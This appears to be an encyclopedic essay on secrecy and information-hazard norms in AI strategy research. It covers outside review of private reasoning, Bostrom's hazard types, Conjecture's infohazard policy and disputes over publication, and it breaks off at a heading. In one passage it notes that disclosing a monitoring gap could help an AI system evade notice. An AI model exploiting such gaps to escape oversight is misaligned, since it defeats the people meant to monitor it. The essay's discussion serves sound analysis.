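# Secrecy and information-hazard norms in AI strategy work, and how unpublished reasoning can still be checked

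## What AI strategy work is and how it gets checked

AI strategy work is reasoning about which actions by companies, governments, funders or researchers would make the outcome of advanced AI better or worse. People at AI companies, research nonprofits, universities and government offices do this work, and their conclusions bear on how fast to build more capable systems, who should build them and what to publish about them. Much of this reasoning stays in private documents. Some authors withhold it because they fear publication would help someone do harm, while others have commercial or tactical reasons or never find time to tidy up a draft. People outside the author's circle then have to judge the conclusion, or only the decision that followed from it, without seeing the argument.

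Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson use the term more narrowly. Writing for Convergence, an organisation that studies existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), they define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", and AI strategy as the part of it that aims to reduce existential risk from AI. They place strategy between values research, which is about what is worth wanting, and tactics research, which is about how to carry out a plan. For example, a strategic plan might include the goal of reducing competition around human-level AI, and how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments would then be a tactical question. They admit that the boundary is gradual. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, defines AI strategy more loosely as research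 that informs interventions to make AI go better. The looser definition fits practice better, because a company that debates whether to delay a product is doing strategy even if nobody involved is thinking about existential risk.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, list about 400 research questions, many of them strategic. One is whether governments should build the means to halt frontier AI development everywhere, or whether the United States should run a national project and try to reach advanced AI first. Others are how to measure the American lead and how a national project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous. Stein-Perlman's inventory of what AI companies can do raises the smaller question of whether a company should open itself to an external auditor.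 Strategy authors are seldom neutral about the answers. Barnett and Scher, for example, favour the halt and think a national project carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

### Why experiments settle so little

A sceptic can usually test a claim in technical AI research by experiment. If a team reports that a new training method halves the rate at which a model invents citations, another team can apply the method and count the invented citations. A strategist's conclusion that a company should have delayed a release by six months cannot be tested this way, because nobody can rerun events with the delay. Rozendal and colleagues concede that the value of a strategy project is hard to assess even after it has ended, because consequences are difficult to trace back to a particular piece of research.

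Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy". On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. They argue that physics has survived much poor judgment because its hypotheses are easy to test. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to give it up. Such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Most AI strategy questions are well towards the fuzzy end of the spectrum.

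Technical work can also be hard to check, though. Bowkis and colleagues write mainly about alignment research, the technical effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They argue that it too lacks safe feedback loops, since a developer might learn only after deploying a dangerous system that its safety assessment was too optimistic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith similarly separates alignment work that people can evaluate through empirical feedback and formal methods from work he calls conceptual. Scientists in general check only some results by independent repetition and accept many on trust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) points out.

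Parts of strategy are testable, too. If a strategist forecasts that a rival will have a certain system within a year, anyone who can find out what the rival has can check the forecast a year later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report on predictions about AI that is about as broadly capable as humans, sorts the disputes behind diverging forecasts into empirical and conceptual ones. Later events will settle at least some of the empirical disputes, but usually after somebody has acted on the forecast. A strategist who wants to catch a mistake before it does damage therefore mostly has to rely on a critical reader.

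### The forms it takes

A reader's options depend a good deal on the kind of document. Anyone can read a published report, quote it and object to it. Barnett and Scher make this easier than most authors do by including an appendix on key points of disagreement and asking for corrections where they have misrepresented other people's scenarios.

A shared draft goes to a handful of people, typically as an online document they can comment on. One commenter under the post by Rozendal and colleagues had heard that a "fair bit" of AI strategy discussion took place in Google documents shared among people at OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed. One of the post's authors confirmed in reply that a "draft-sharing network" existed and recommended it for material too hazardous to post.

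Internal memos go to an organisation's own staff, and outsiders mostly see them by accident. In March 2026 the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic apologised for a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's staff gullible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* covers a memo in which OpenAI's new revenue chief set out the company's strategy for employees and claimed that Anthropic's accounting made its revenue look bigger than it was. Claims about a rival's accounting belong to commercial strategy rather than AI strategy, but this one shows a weakness of internal memos. It was a damaging claim addressed only to OpenAI's own employees, and Anthropic could dispute it only because somebody leaked the memo.

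Stein-Perlman distinguishes a plan, which describes how the relevant actors will behave, from a playbook, which gives a different plan for each way the world might turn out. A company can publish either one and keep its reasons in an internal memo. Outsiders can then hold the company to its plan, but they have little basis for judging whether the plan is wise.

### What a check requires

Careful authors need critics not only to catch occasional slips but also because their conclusions depend on background assumptions. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, a 1996 philosophical essay, Longino argues that evidence never supports a theory without such assumptions. For example, data may show that two things occur together, while the theory says that one causes the other, so inferring the theory from the data requires further assumptions. People with different assumptions can therefore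 take the same data as evidence for different conclusions.

This could easily happen in strategy work. Suppose two analysts learn that a rival company has bought an enormous number of chips. One assumes the rival would race no matter what and concludes that her own company should speed up. The other thinks the rival is reacting to her company and concludes that it should slow down. Neither has misread the evidence. If everyone in the office shares the first analyst's assumption, nobody is likely to notice that it is an assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Longino, critical interaction among people is the only check on such assumptions. Rozendal and colleagues make the related point that people's mental models in young fields are often wrong because they have had less thought and no exposure to feedback.

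Not every exchange of opinions will do. Longino sets four conditions for a community whose criticism works: it has recognised forums for criticism, it changes its beliefs in response, it has public standards to which critics can appeal, and it reaches consensus through argument rather than through power or the exclusion of dissenters. She has whole scientific communities in mind. For one document and one reader, her conditions suggest five requirements:

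1. The reader sees the premises as well as the conclusion.
2. The reader has the competence to test them.
3. The reader is independent of the author.
4. The reader can report an objection.
5. The reader gets an answer.

One person may not have all the expertise a document requires. The philosopher John Hardwig, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that no single participant in a large physics experiment fully understands the evidence, so each specialist has to take the others' results on trust. A strategy paper can easily combine claims about future computing power, Chinese politics and the psychology of executives, so its author may need three readers, one for each subject.

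Independence involves more than honesty. Another philosopher in the same survey, Torsten Wilholt, points out that researchers constantly choose which kind of error to guard against by asking which would be worse. Anyone who relies on their results also relies on those value judgments. A strategist who dreads falling behind will accept thin evidence that a rival is close, perhaps in good faith, and a colleague with the same dread will find that evidence adequate.

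The freedom to report an objection matters most when the author would rather not hear it, because an objection sent only to the author may go no further. The author can answer by changing the argument or by explaining why the objection fails. Longino insists that a community must do more than tolerate dissent, so it is not enough for an author to thank every critic and change nothing.

Outside review means critical reading by people who do not answer to the author or the author's organisation and who are free to report what they find. It guarantees independence and freedom to report, but not the other three requirements, so even a fully independent reviewer may have seen too little to judge.

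Not everybody has to read everything. Kevin Zollman modelled researchers as a network and found, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that groups whose members talked only to their neighbours were more likely to settle on the correct hypothesis than groups in which everyone talked to everyone, because dense communication can lead a group to drop a good idea too early. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner later showed that the effect disappears when the model has more researchers or when the competing hypotheses differ more in their chances of success, so it would be rash to build a policy on it. Still, it suggests that several small circles, each trying its own approach, need not reason worse than one large forum, though a single closed circle gets no such benefit.

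### Four kinds of reader

Strategy authors can ask colleagues, invited outsiders, funders or the public to check their work. The table describes the usual case for each group, but individual readers will differ.

| Reader | Sees the premises | Competence | Independence | Can report an objection | Gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Usually all of them | High, especially on in-house facts | Weak: same employer, often the same outlook | Inside the organisation | Often, and quickly |
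| Invited outsider | Those the author chooses to show | Usually high, since the author looks for it | Moderate: the author picks the reader | To the author; to others only if the terms allow | Usually, in private |
| Funder | Those in the application or briefing | Varies widely | Moderate: does not answer to the author, but has a stake in the project | Through the funding decision | Usually, because money is at stake |
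| Public | Only the published ones | From none to the best in the field | Strong | Freely | Only if the author cares to reply |

Colleagues are the easiest readers to find. In a comment on the post by Rozendal and colleagues, Wei Dai complained that professional strategists hardly engaged with the ideas he published. Someone replied that people at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI already had plenty of contact with others who could give them quick feedback. This was a plausible guess, and it shows how a group can feel well reviewed without hearing from anyone who starts from different assumptions.

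Invited outsiders can bring in those different assumptions if the author wants them. An author who would prefer a friendly reader can usually find one, and may not notice doing so.

Funders have the most leverage. A foundation can refuse a grant until a nonprofit answers its questions, and a large investor can similarly press a company. But few funders are specialists in every subject they pay for, and a funder who has already backed a strategy has some reason to go on believing in it. Rozendal and colleagues urge researchers to write up their strategic ideas partly so that donors can understand the considerations that matter in the field, which suggests that donors don't already understand them.

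Anyone can object to a published argument, including the harshest critics an author could find, but it is much less certain that they will. Wei Dai posted his ideas publicly and could not tell whether the professionals had missed his posts or felt uncomfortable discussing such things in public. This is one person's experience, but it shows that an author can publish and still go unchecked.

### An invented example: the frontier memo

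Imagine an AI company whose strategy team writes an internal memo. No real company wrote it. The team argues that the company should stay at the frontier, which is to say that it should keep building systems at least as capable as anyone else's. The frontier memo has four premises:

1. A rival will reach a given capability within 12 months. (Say that the capability is doing most of an AI researcher's job.)
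2. The rival is less careful than the company.
3. The company could spend a six-month lead on safety.
4. By staying ahead, the company does not speed the rival up.

Suppose the company, at full pace, would reach the capability in six months. It would then have six more months to study the system and fix its problems before the rival reaches the same capability with a less safe system.

The 12-month estimate depends on confidential facts, including the company's measurements of how quickly its unreleased models are improving and what its staff have heard about the rival's plans. The premise about the lead is also based on confidential information, in this case an internal roadmap and what the safety team would do with the time. The company would not want the rival to read any of this. The other two premises can be debated publicly, because outsiders can compare the two companies' published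 safety policies and accident records and study how AI companies have reacted to one another's releases.

The premises also depend on one another. If the company's progress spurs the rival to arrive in month nine instead of month 12, the lead shrinks from six months to three, and the less careful system appears three months earlier. An outsider can also question the word "could" without seeing any confidential material, because a company that could spend six months on safety may spend only six weeks once it has a finished product and customers waiting.

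Each kind of reader would see a different part of the memo. A colleague can open the files behind the 12-month estimate but may hold shares in the company. An investor might get a summary, and also has a financial stake in the conclusion. An invited academic could examine all four premises if the company shows her the files and lets her say what she found. The public would get, at best, the arguments about the rival's carelessness and about whether the company is speeding the rival up. A critic might still refute the team's argument with those alone, since it depends on all four premises, but to accept it the critic would have to take the 12-month estimate and the plans for the lead on trust.

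## Information hazards and the other reasons for keeping work private

The company with the frontier memo has a reason to hide its 12-month estimate, because the rival could use it. Staff might also call the memo an "infohazard" (information hazard), meaning that the world would be less safe if it got out. The two reasons call for different precautions. An author who fears only the rival can show the memo to any discreet academic, but one who thinks it could help somebody cause a disaster has to worry about every additional reader.

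### Bostrom's definition

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out false information, which does harm in more obvious ways. Strictly speaking, a forecast that a rival is 12 months away is an information hazard only if it is right. An author who withholds the forecast from critics as an information hazard is therefore assuming that it is right, which is what the critics would have checked.

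Under this definition, information also counts as a hazard if it poses a risk of harm, even if its benefits are greater. Bostrom thinks the best response in many cases is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm. Calling a document an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to withhold it.

Bostrom first sorts hazards by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In strategy work, it might be a list of the substations that supply a country's largest data centres, compiled by an analyst who wants them better protected. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. His example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, since a well-prepared developer could work out the rest. A strategist might suggest that one government could stall another's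 AI industry by pressuring a single supplier, and officials could then identify the supplier themselves.

An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of options, and a publication that points to the best ones shortens the search. For example, a security team might read 50 published papers on stealing AI models and rank the methods by how well they would work against its own company. The ranking would be valuable to a thief even though it contains no new facts. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

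A template hazard is the risk that people will copy an example, as when a competitor imitates a firm's organisation or a person picks up the habits of a bad role model. The frontier memo could become a template because any company could describe itself as the careful developer and its rival as the careless one. If several did, each would have a written justification for racing the others.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. Several of these types fit strategy documents:

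- Enemy and competitiveness hazards: an enemy or a competitor grows stronger by learning something. A leaked roadmap could do this, and Bostrom counts the loss of intellectual property as a special case.
- Commitment hazard: learning something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action. A government might threaten to cut off trade with anyone who breaks an AI treaty, then learn from its own economists that it could not afford to.
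- Norm hazard: true information upsets expectations on which a good norm depends. A report that most companies are quietly breaking a safety promise gives the others a reason to break it too.
- Embarrassment hazard: disclosure causes distress or damages a reputation. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to make the debate worse.
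- Development hazard: progress in a field creates dangerous capabilities, whoever happens to be competing. An analyst who works out the cheapest route to human-level AI, only in order to forecast its arrival, may have produced one.

Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards includes trade secrets and embarrassing facts along with pathogen genomes. A company can therefore correctly call a document an information hazard in his sense when its release would harm only the company, though most people who hear the term will imagine something worse.

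### Two meanings of "infohazard"

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, published its internal infohazard policy in 2022 and began by calling the term "infohazard" underspecified. People had used it for information they would rather not know because hearing it would harm them, such as the ending of a novel, to take a mild example. They had also used it for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong hands, such as the genome of a deadly virus, even though reading the genome does not harm a biologist.

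Someone who asks to see a document that could hurt only its reader can weigh the risk and accept it. Their consent isn't enough if the document could help someone cause a catastrophe, because other people bear the risk and the reader may even benefit from knowing. A person told only that a memo is "infohazardous" can't tell whether the author is withholding it for their safety or for other people's.

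Some writers use "exfohazard" for information that is dangerous to others if it gets out. The post *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* treats it as a kind of secret that the person who hears it may not recognize as one. The post also describes how such a secret can leak by accident when a researcher hears an idea in confidence, half-consciously follows the line of work it suggests, rederives the idea, and then feels free to share it as an independent discovery.

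### How Conjecture's policy works

Conjecture's policy deals with the danger to everyone, and only with one form of it: information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI. It explicitly excludes public relations and reputational hazards. Every internal project gets one of three labels:

1. Secret: only named individuals may know, and some of them may be outsiders. An access document lists them. They may discuss nothing about the project with anyone else, apart from items they have agreed in writing to put on a whitelist.
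2. Private: members of named groups may know, for example the staff of Conjecture and of Redwood, another alignment organisation. They may not publish the information in a paper or on a forum. Conjecture advises staff to use this label sparingly, because it is often unclear who belongs to a group.
3. Public: anyone may know, although Conjecture still asks its staff to be discreet.

An "infohazard coordinator", who at Conjecture was the chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. When a project starts, the coordinator and the project leader discuss what it covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should know, and then choose a label. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably lead to more capable AI should start as secret by default.

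A member who wants to share a secret with another person first talks to the project leader and then informs everyone already on the list. If someone objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also veto a newcomer whom the whole team wants, but only based on private information.

Under Conjecture's policy, making a project less secret requires more people's agreement than making it more secret. A project moves from secret to private only if all its members and the coordinator agree. To make private information public, all the members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting those outsiders when it published the policy. Someone who wants to make an existing project secret has to persuade the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader. Conjecture also urges care when making a project secret, because hiding something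 that used to be open can attract attention.

Conjecture defends this caution with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% only 4%. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, but it is a fair reason to keep the lists short. It does not help anyone decide whether a given project is dangerous.

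Conjecture gives five examples of presumptive infohazards. Three are code, techniques and theories that make training faster. The other two concern techniques that other people have already published. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture has used such a technique, or even that it is interested in one, because this would draw attention to the idea, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Competitors would also like to know which techniques Conjecture uses or is interested in, so the rule protects its commercial position whether or not anyone intended it to.

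### Six other reasons

Strategy authors have at least six reasons to keep work private even when publishing it would not endanger the public. One is to protect trade secrets, which are worth money because competitors lack them. Another is to protect a bargaining position, for instance by hiding the weakest treaty a government would sign. A third is to protect a reputation by withholding anything that would make the author or the organisation look bad.

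Contracts can silence people who would otherwise talk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had offered him nearly a million dollars in equity if he signed a nondisclosure agreement on leaving, and that he had refused. Someone who accepts such an offer may stay silent for years about things that are neither dangerous nor commercially valuable.

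Personal privacy matters when a document describes individuals, as a study of why safety researchers resign would have to. Many drafts stay private only because nobody has spent the week needed to check the figures and explain the abbreviations.

| Reason | Who would be harmed | Does the reason expire? | Who could safely read the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard to the public | People outside the organisation, possibly a great many | When others find the information anyway or somebody builds a defence; sometimes never | Few people: those who would neither misuse it nor let it spread |
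| Trade secret | The company and its investors | When rivals catch up or the method goes out of date | Anyone discreet who has no tie to a competitor |
| Bargaining position | The side that reveals its limits | When the talks end, unless the same parties will meet again | Anyone who will not tell the other side |
| Reputation | The author, the organisation or its leaders | Slowly, as the people involved move on | Anyone discreet, though the author may not want a candid reader |
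| Contract | The other party, and the author if that party sues | On the date in the contract, or when the other party consents | Whomever the contract allows |
| Personal privacy | The people in the document | Seldom in their lifetimes, unless they consent | A discreet reader who needs the details; often anyone, after redaction |
| Cost of tidying up | Nobody, though the author would lose working time | When somebody finishes the draft | Anyone who can put up with a rough draft |

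The last column matters most for outside review. A hazard to the public is the only reason for privacy that makes each extra reader add to the risk for strangers. A contract may also rule out readers, but the parties can change it. When work is private for any of the other five reasons, an author who wants a competent outside critic can usually find one who could read the document safely.

### Four hard cases

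A short timeline estimate, meaning a prediction that AGI will arrive within a few years, may be kept private for more than one reason. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recounts in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when AI would arrive. They argued that a real conversation about this among rationalists, the online community around MIRI, would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous, which is a claim about harm to the public. Taylor later published similar forecasting work and invites readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it is. She also recalls executives discouraging her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and of CFAR, a closely connected organisation. She doesn't claim that the brand was the real reason for blocking the post, but an employee who feels both pressures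 will find it hard to tell which one explains a request for secrecy.

By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI treated a similar estimate as confidential. He had written a brainstorming document on safety and security and, in remarks quoted by NDTV, said he shared it with "three external researchers for feedback". According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that he had removed the sensitive information first and that such sharing was normal at the company. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. Futurism reports that OpenAI disagreed with his characterisation of its work.

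A planning date can be a trade secret, because rivals can learn from it how much time a company thinks it has. But the blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that this one was already part of the official public mission of OpenAI's Superalignment team, the group working on control of future systems. If he is right, the line revealed little to competitors and added little danger to the world. The most likely reason for keeping it private is then contractual, since an employer can forbid staff to share internal documents regardless of their content.

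A list of weaknesses in a company's safety plan is harder to classify, because different lines can carry different risks. "Our monitoring system does not read this type of file" could help a thief or an AI system that is trying to escape notice, so it is a data hazard. "We have never tested the monitoring system" would help an attacker much less and is mostly embarrassing. A competent reviewer and the company's board both need to see both lines.

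Aschenbrenner also wrote an internal memo warning about OpenAI's security and shared it with board members. He says that human resources called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive", and that the company later gave it as a major reason for firing him. He told Patel that the leak allegation concerned only the brainstorming document. If his account is accurate, the company's complaint about the memo had little to do with information hazards, because a company's directors are among the safest people to warn about its security.

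Publishing an argument that a race can be won might do harm if people believe it. If a government's advisers show that their country could reach advanced AI well ahead of its rivals, a rival who reads the argument may speed up, and other governments may copy it. Publication could also weaken the government's bargaining position in treaty talks and make the advisers look reckless. Yet the general reasoning is often safe to publish. Bostrom, for example, argues in print, without revealing anyone's plans, that a country with a large military lead may end up worse off by extending it, because secrets may leak faster as the gap grows, so that both sides reach more destructive weapons sooner. In a paper about a real race, the sensitive part is more likely to be the estimate of who is ahead and by how much.

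Arguments about the future of AI can also have commercial value, sometimes even after publication. After leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published a widely read manifesto on the subject and, according to Fortune (2025), turned it into the investment thesis for a hedge fund.

An organisation may keep its list of failed projects private even though publishing it would be mostly harmless. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, notes how hard it is for academics to publish negative results. He thinks apparent gaps in the machine-learning literature are often places where PhD students tried something and it failed. A company's list would spare other people the same dead ends, so the company may treat it as a trade secret. If the failures were attempts to build more capable AI, the list could even be a mild hazard, because it would narrow the search for what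 works. A small nonprofit, however, is more likely to publish nothing because nobody wants to spend a month writing up failures and because the list would look bad. Its funders could read the list without endangering anyone, but they are probably the people its director would least want to see it.

### One label for several reasons

Most documents would combine several of these reasons, and a label usually applies to the whole document. Conjecture labels whole projects or repositories because one secret is easier to track than 100, and it concedes that this will keep more material secret than necessary. Its whitelist lets members release harmless items, but they have to make the effort to do so.

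People can also deliberately apply the label too broadly. Beren complains that leaders can avoid questions about a decision by saying their reasons are infohazardous. He also thinks that people gain status by claiming to hold dangerous ideas, and that nobody can expose an exaggerated claim if the idea stays secret. Bostrom quotes a similar observation about national security from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that in a culture of secrecy "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". Conjecture tried to prevent this by stating that access to a secret is not a sign of rank and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one does not. Beren reports that, in his experience in the alignment community, status and access become linked anyway.

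He would allow the label only if there is strong empirical evidence that an idea advances AI capabilities by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that it works on real systems at scale. The idea must also have no bearing on safety and must not already be reasonably well known in the field. This filter is sensible for technical ideas but too narrow for strategy. The list of substations would not qualify for the label, because it contains no machine-learning technique, but publishing it would still be unwise.

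It is more useful for a strategy author to ask who would be harmed by each part of the document. In the frontier memo, the company's measurements of its unreleased models and its plans for the six-month lead are trade secrets. What staff have heard about the rival's plans may expose the person who told them, which is a matter of privacy and perhaps of contract. The claim that the rival is careless could embarrass the company by starting a public quarrel. The strongest reason to consider the memo a public hazard is that the rival might read the whole argument and speed up. If the team stamps "infohazard" on the cover, a reader outside the company can't tell that the label applies to one possible effect of the memo and that most of its contents are confidential for more ordinary reasons.

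## The argument for withholding strategy work

The team behind the frontier memo may decide that it is too dangerous to show to anyone outside the company. This can look excessive, because the memo consists of forecasts and opinions and contains neither code nor the genome of a virus. The general argument for withholding such documents has five premises:

1. Some strategy reasoning would do harm if it spread.
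2. Authors cannot reliably tell in advance which reasoning this is.
3. Publication is hard to reverse.
4. Others would not soon reach the same ideas.
5. The checking that authors lose by staying silent is worth less than the harm they avoid.

Anyone who accepts all five claims should keep strategy work private unless there is a specific reason to release it. MIRI's 2018 policy rests on a version of this argument. The general rule depends heavily on the claim that authors can't pick out the dangerous documents, since if they could, they would withhold only those.

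### How strategy could do harm

Strategy work could do harm by making a race between AI developers closer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom imagines a team that needs six more months to build and test controls after the rest of its system works. A team with a comfortable lead can take that time, but in a close race it may have to choose between skipping the work and losing the lead to someone less careful. Bostrom is thinking mainly of code and scientific results, which help the followers catch up. But he also cites a simple model in which more openness about capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average, even if nobody learns anything that helps them build AI. The frontier memo's 12-month estimate is information of this sort.

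Bostrom does not think that all openness has this effect, and he assesses several kinds separately. The examples in the last column are invented.

| What becomes public | Bostrom's assessment | Example from strategy work |
|---|---|---|
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome, because it can build trust between competitors | A promise to share the benefits of advanced AI |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if it gives away little else | A plan for testing a finished system over six months |
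| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may get worse | An estimate that a rival is 12 months away |
| Science and source code | Risky late in the race, perhaps harmless earlier | An appendix on how an unreleased model works |

The frontier memo's main argument does not fit neatly into any row. Bostrom expects openness about goals to help because competitors who feel they would gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. A memo that calls a rival careless and recommends staying ahead of it would do little to reassure that rival.

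Rozendal and colleagues argue that strategy research is less likely to cause direct harm because its recommendations are general and so further from anyone's actions, which leaves more chances to correct a mistake. This is convincing for a paper on whether treaties tend to slow races, but much less so for a memo on what one company should do this year. So it is easy to accept that some strategy reasoning would do harm if published, and the disagreement is over how much of it would.

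### The 2019 dispute over public strategy work

In 2019, commenters on the post by Rozendal and colleagues discussed whether to create a public forum for AI strategy. One argued that public strategy work probably has negative expected value because "if it is good, it will run into infohazards", and if it is bad, it will create confusion. The same commenter expected prudent funders to avoid such a forum.

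The reply called this a very strong claim, because strategy covers much more than how to deal with other actors. It gave two examples of good public work with positive expected value. Eric Drexler's "Reframing Superintelligence" argues that advanced AI may arrive as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent, and "The Unilateralist's Curse" is a paper about well-meaning people who each act on their own judgment.

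The first participant answered that neither example counted as public in the relevant sense. They said that a private process can produce good public results, but that a good public process would run into information hazards. They asked whether anyone could imagine a public discussion leading to Drexler's ideas.

This answer considerably weakens the original claim. If good strategy papers can be published without doing harm, then good work does not always run into information hazards. The remaining claim is that open discussion is more dangerous than the finished paper, presumably because people say things in discussion that a careful author would cut. That is plausible, but it justifies only drafting in private before publishing, not permanent silence.

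The worry about confusion also applies to private work, because a bad private memo may circulate among the people who can act on it, with fewer critics to stop them. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence of how often public strategy work had done harm. One of the post's authors thought the benefits outweighed a manageable risk, but admitted to a limited understanding of information hazards.

### Attackers and defenders

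A dangerous idea may still be worth publishing if it helps the people who guard against the danger more than the people who would cause it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined this trade-off for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and found that AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments about publication from computer security, where people who discover a software flaw usually warn the manufacturer and then publish. Publication tends to help the defenders there because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, many programs update themselves, and criminals might well have found the flaw anyway.

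Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but does not help other countries defend against one. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often hard to defend against because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

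The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out wider effects such as military instability, and every benefit of publication other than security, so the paper warns against using it alone to decide what to publish. The framework also does not cover the main danger of the frontier memo, that a rival reads it and speeds up.

Shevlane and Dafoe's method is still useful for strategy documents because it focuses on what a defender could do with the information. A company can repair a weakness in its safety plan after a private warning, so publishing the weakness adds little unless the company ignores the warning. A bad argument for racing needs a rebuttal, and the person best able to write one may be someone the author doesn't know. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasted open-source programmers with armies. Programmers learn about their mistakes when others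 can read the code, whereas an army has little to learn from outsiders about where it has laid its mines. Most strategy arguments are more like the code, although a list of vulnerable substations resembles a map of the minefield.

### Whether authors can judge their own ideas

Authors who want to withhold only their dangerous work have no agreed test for which work is dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that there are no commonly adopted standards even for when or how developers should release advanced open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It can also be hard to foresee who will benefit from a piece of work. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a system that writes fake news, partly to help others detect such articles. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team found that once a detector had filtered Grover's output, the remaining articles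 were harder to detect. A freely available detector could therefore help forgers choose which articles to publish.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat's experience shows a different kind of misjudgment. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that in 1939 he realised uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and resolved to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had come to believe he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

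Rotblat recognised the dangerous physics at once, but he later thought he had made strategic mistakes about what two governments would do. An author who cannot judge the effects of publishing may be equally wrong about the effects of staying silent and acting on the unpublished reasoning. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to prefer silence, but it becomes one if the worst result of publishing is much worse than the worst result of withholding, or harder to undo.

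The author's biases may also favour secrecy. Bostrom considers whether an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group should keep less conscientious outsiders away, but notes that most groups will probably think they are such a group. A second opinion would help if it came from someone with a different outlook. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, describes how flu researchers defended experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. They relied on internal reviews, reviewers with closely aligned priorities and general appeals to the value of knowledge. He thinks such methods suit ordinary research, but sees no reason to trust them when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster.

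### What nobody can take back

An author who withholds a document can usually publish it later, but cannot withdraw a published document from everyone who has read it. Until the late 1970s, as Bostrom and his co-authors relate, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced together the mechanism and printed it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. After that, they could not take it back. Bostrom similarly argues that if it is easier to go from closed to open than the other way round, an AI developer that starts out open gives up a valuable option.

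Strategy work that is withheld can still be published later, but a mistake in it may then be found too late to correct, because other people will not delay their decisions until publication. If the frontier company acts on its memo for a year before publishing it, a critic who then shows that the company was speeding the rival up will be a year late. The company cannot take back its own releases or the rival's response to them.

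Irreversibility also matters less for information that soon goes out of date. It is a better reason to withhold a general idea that could still help someone cause a disaster decades from now than to withhold an estimate that a rival is 12 months away.

### The unilateralist's curse

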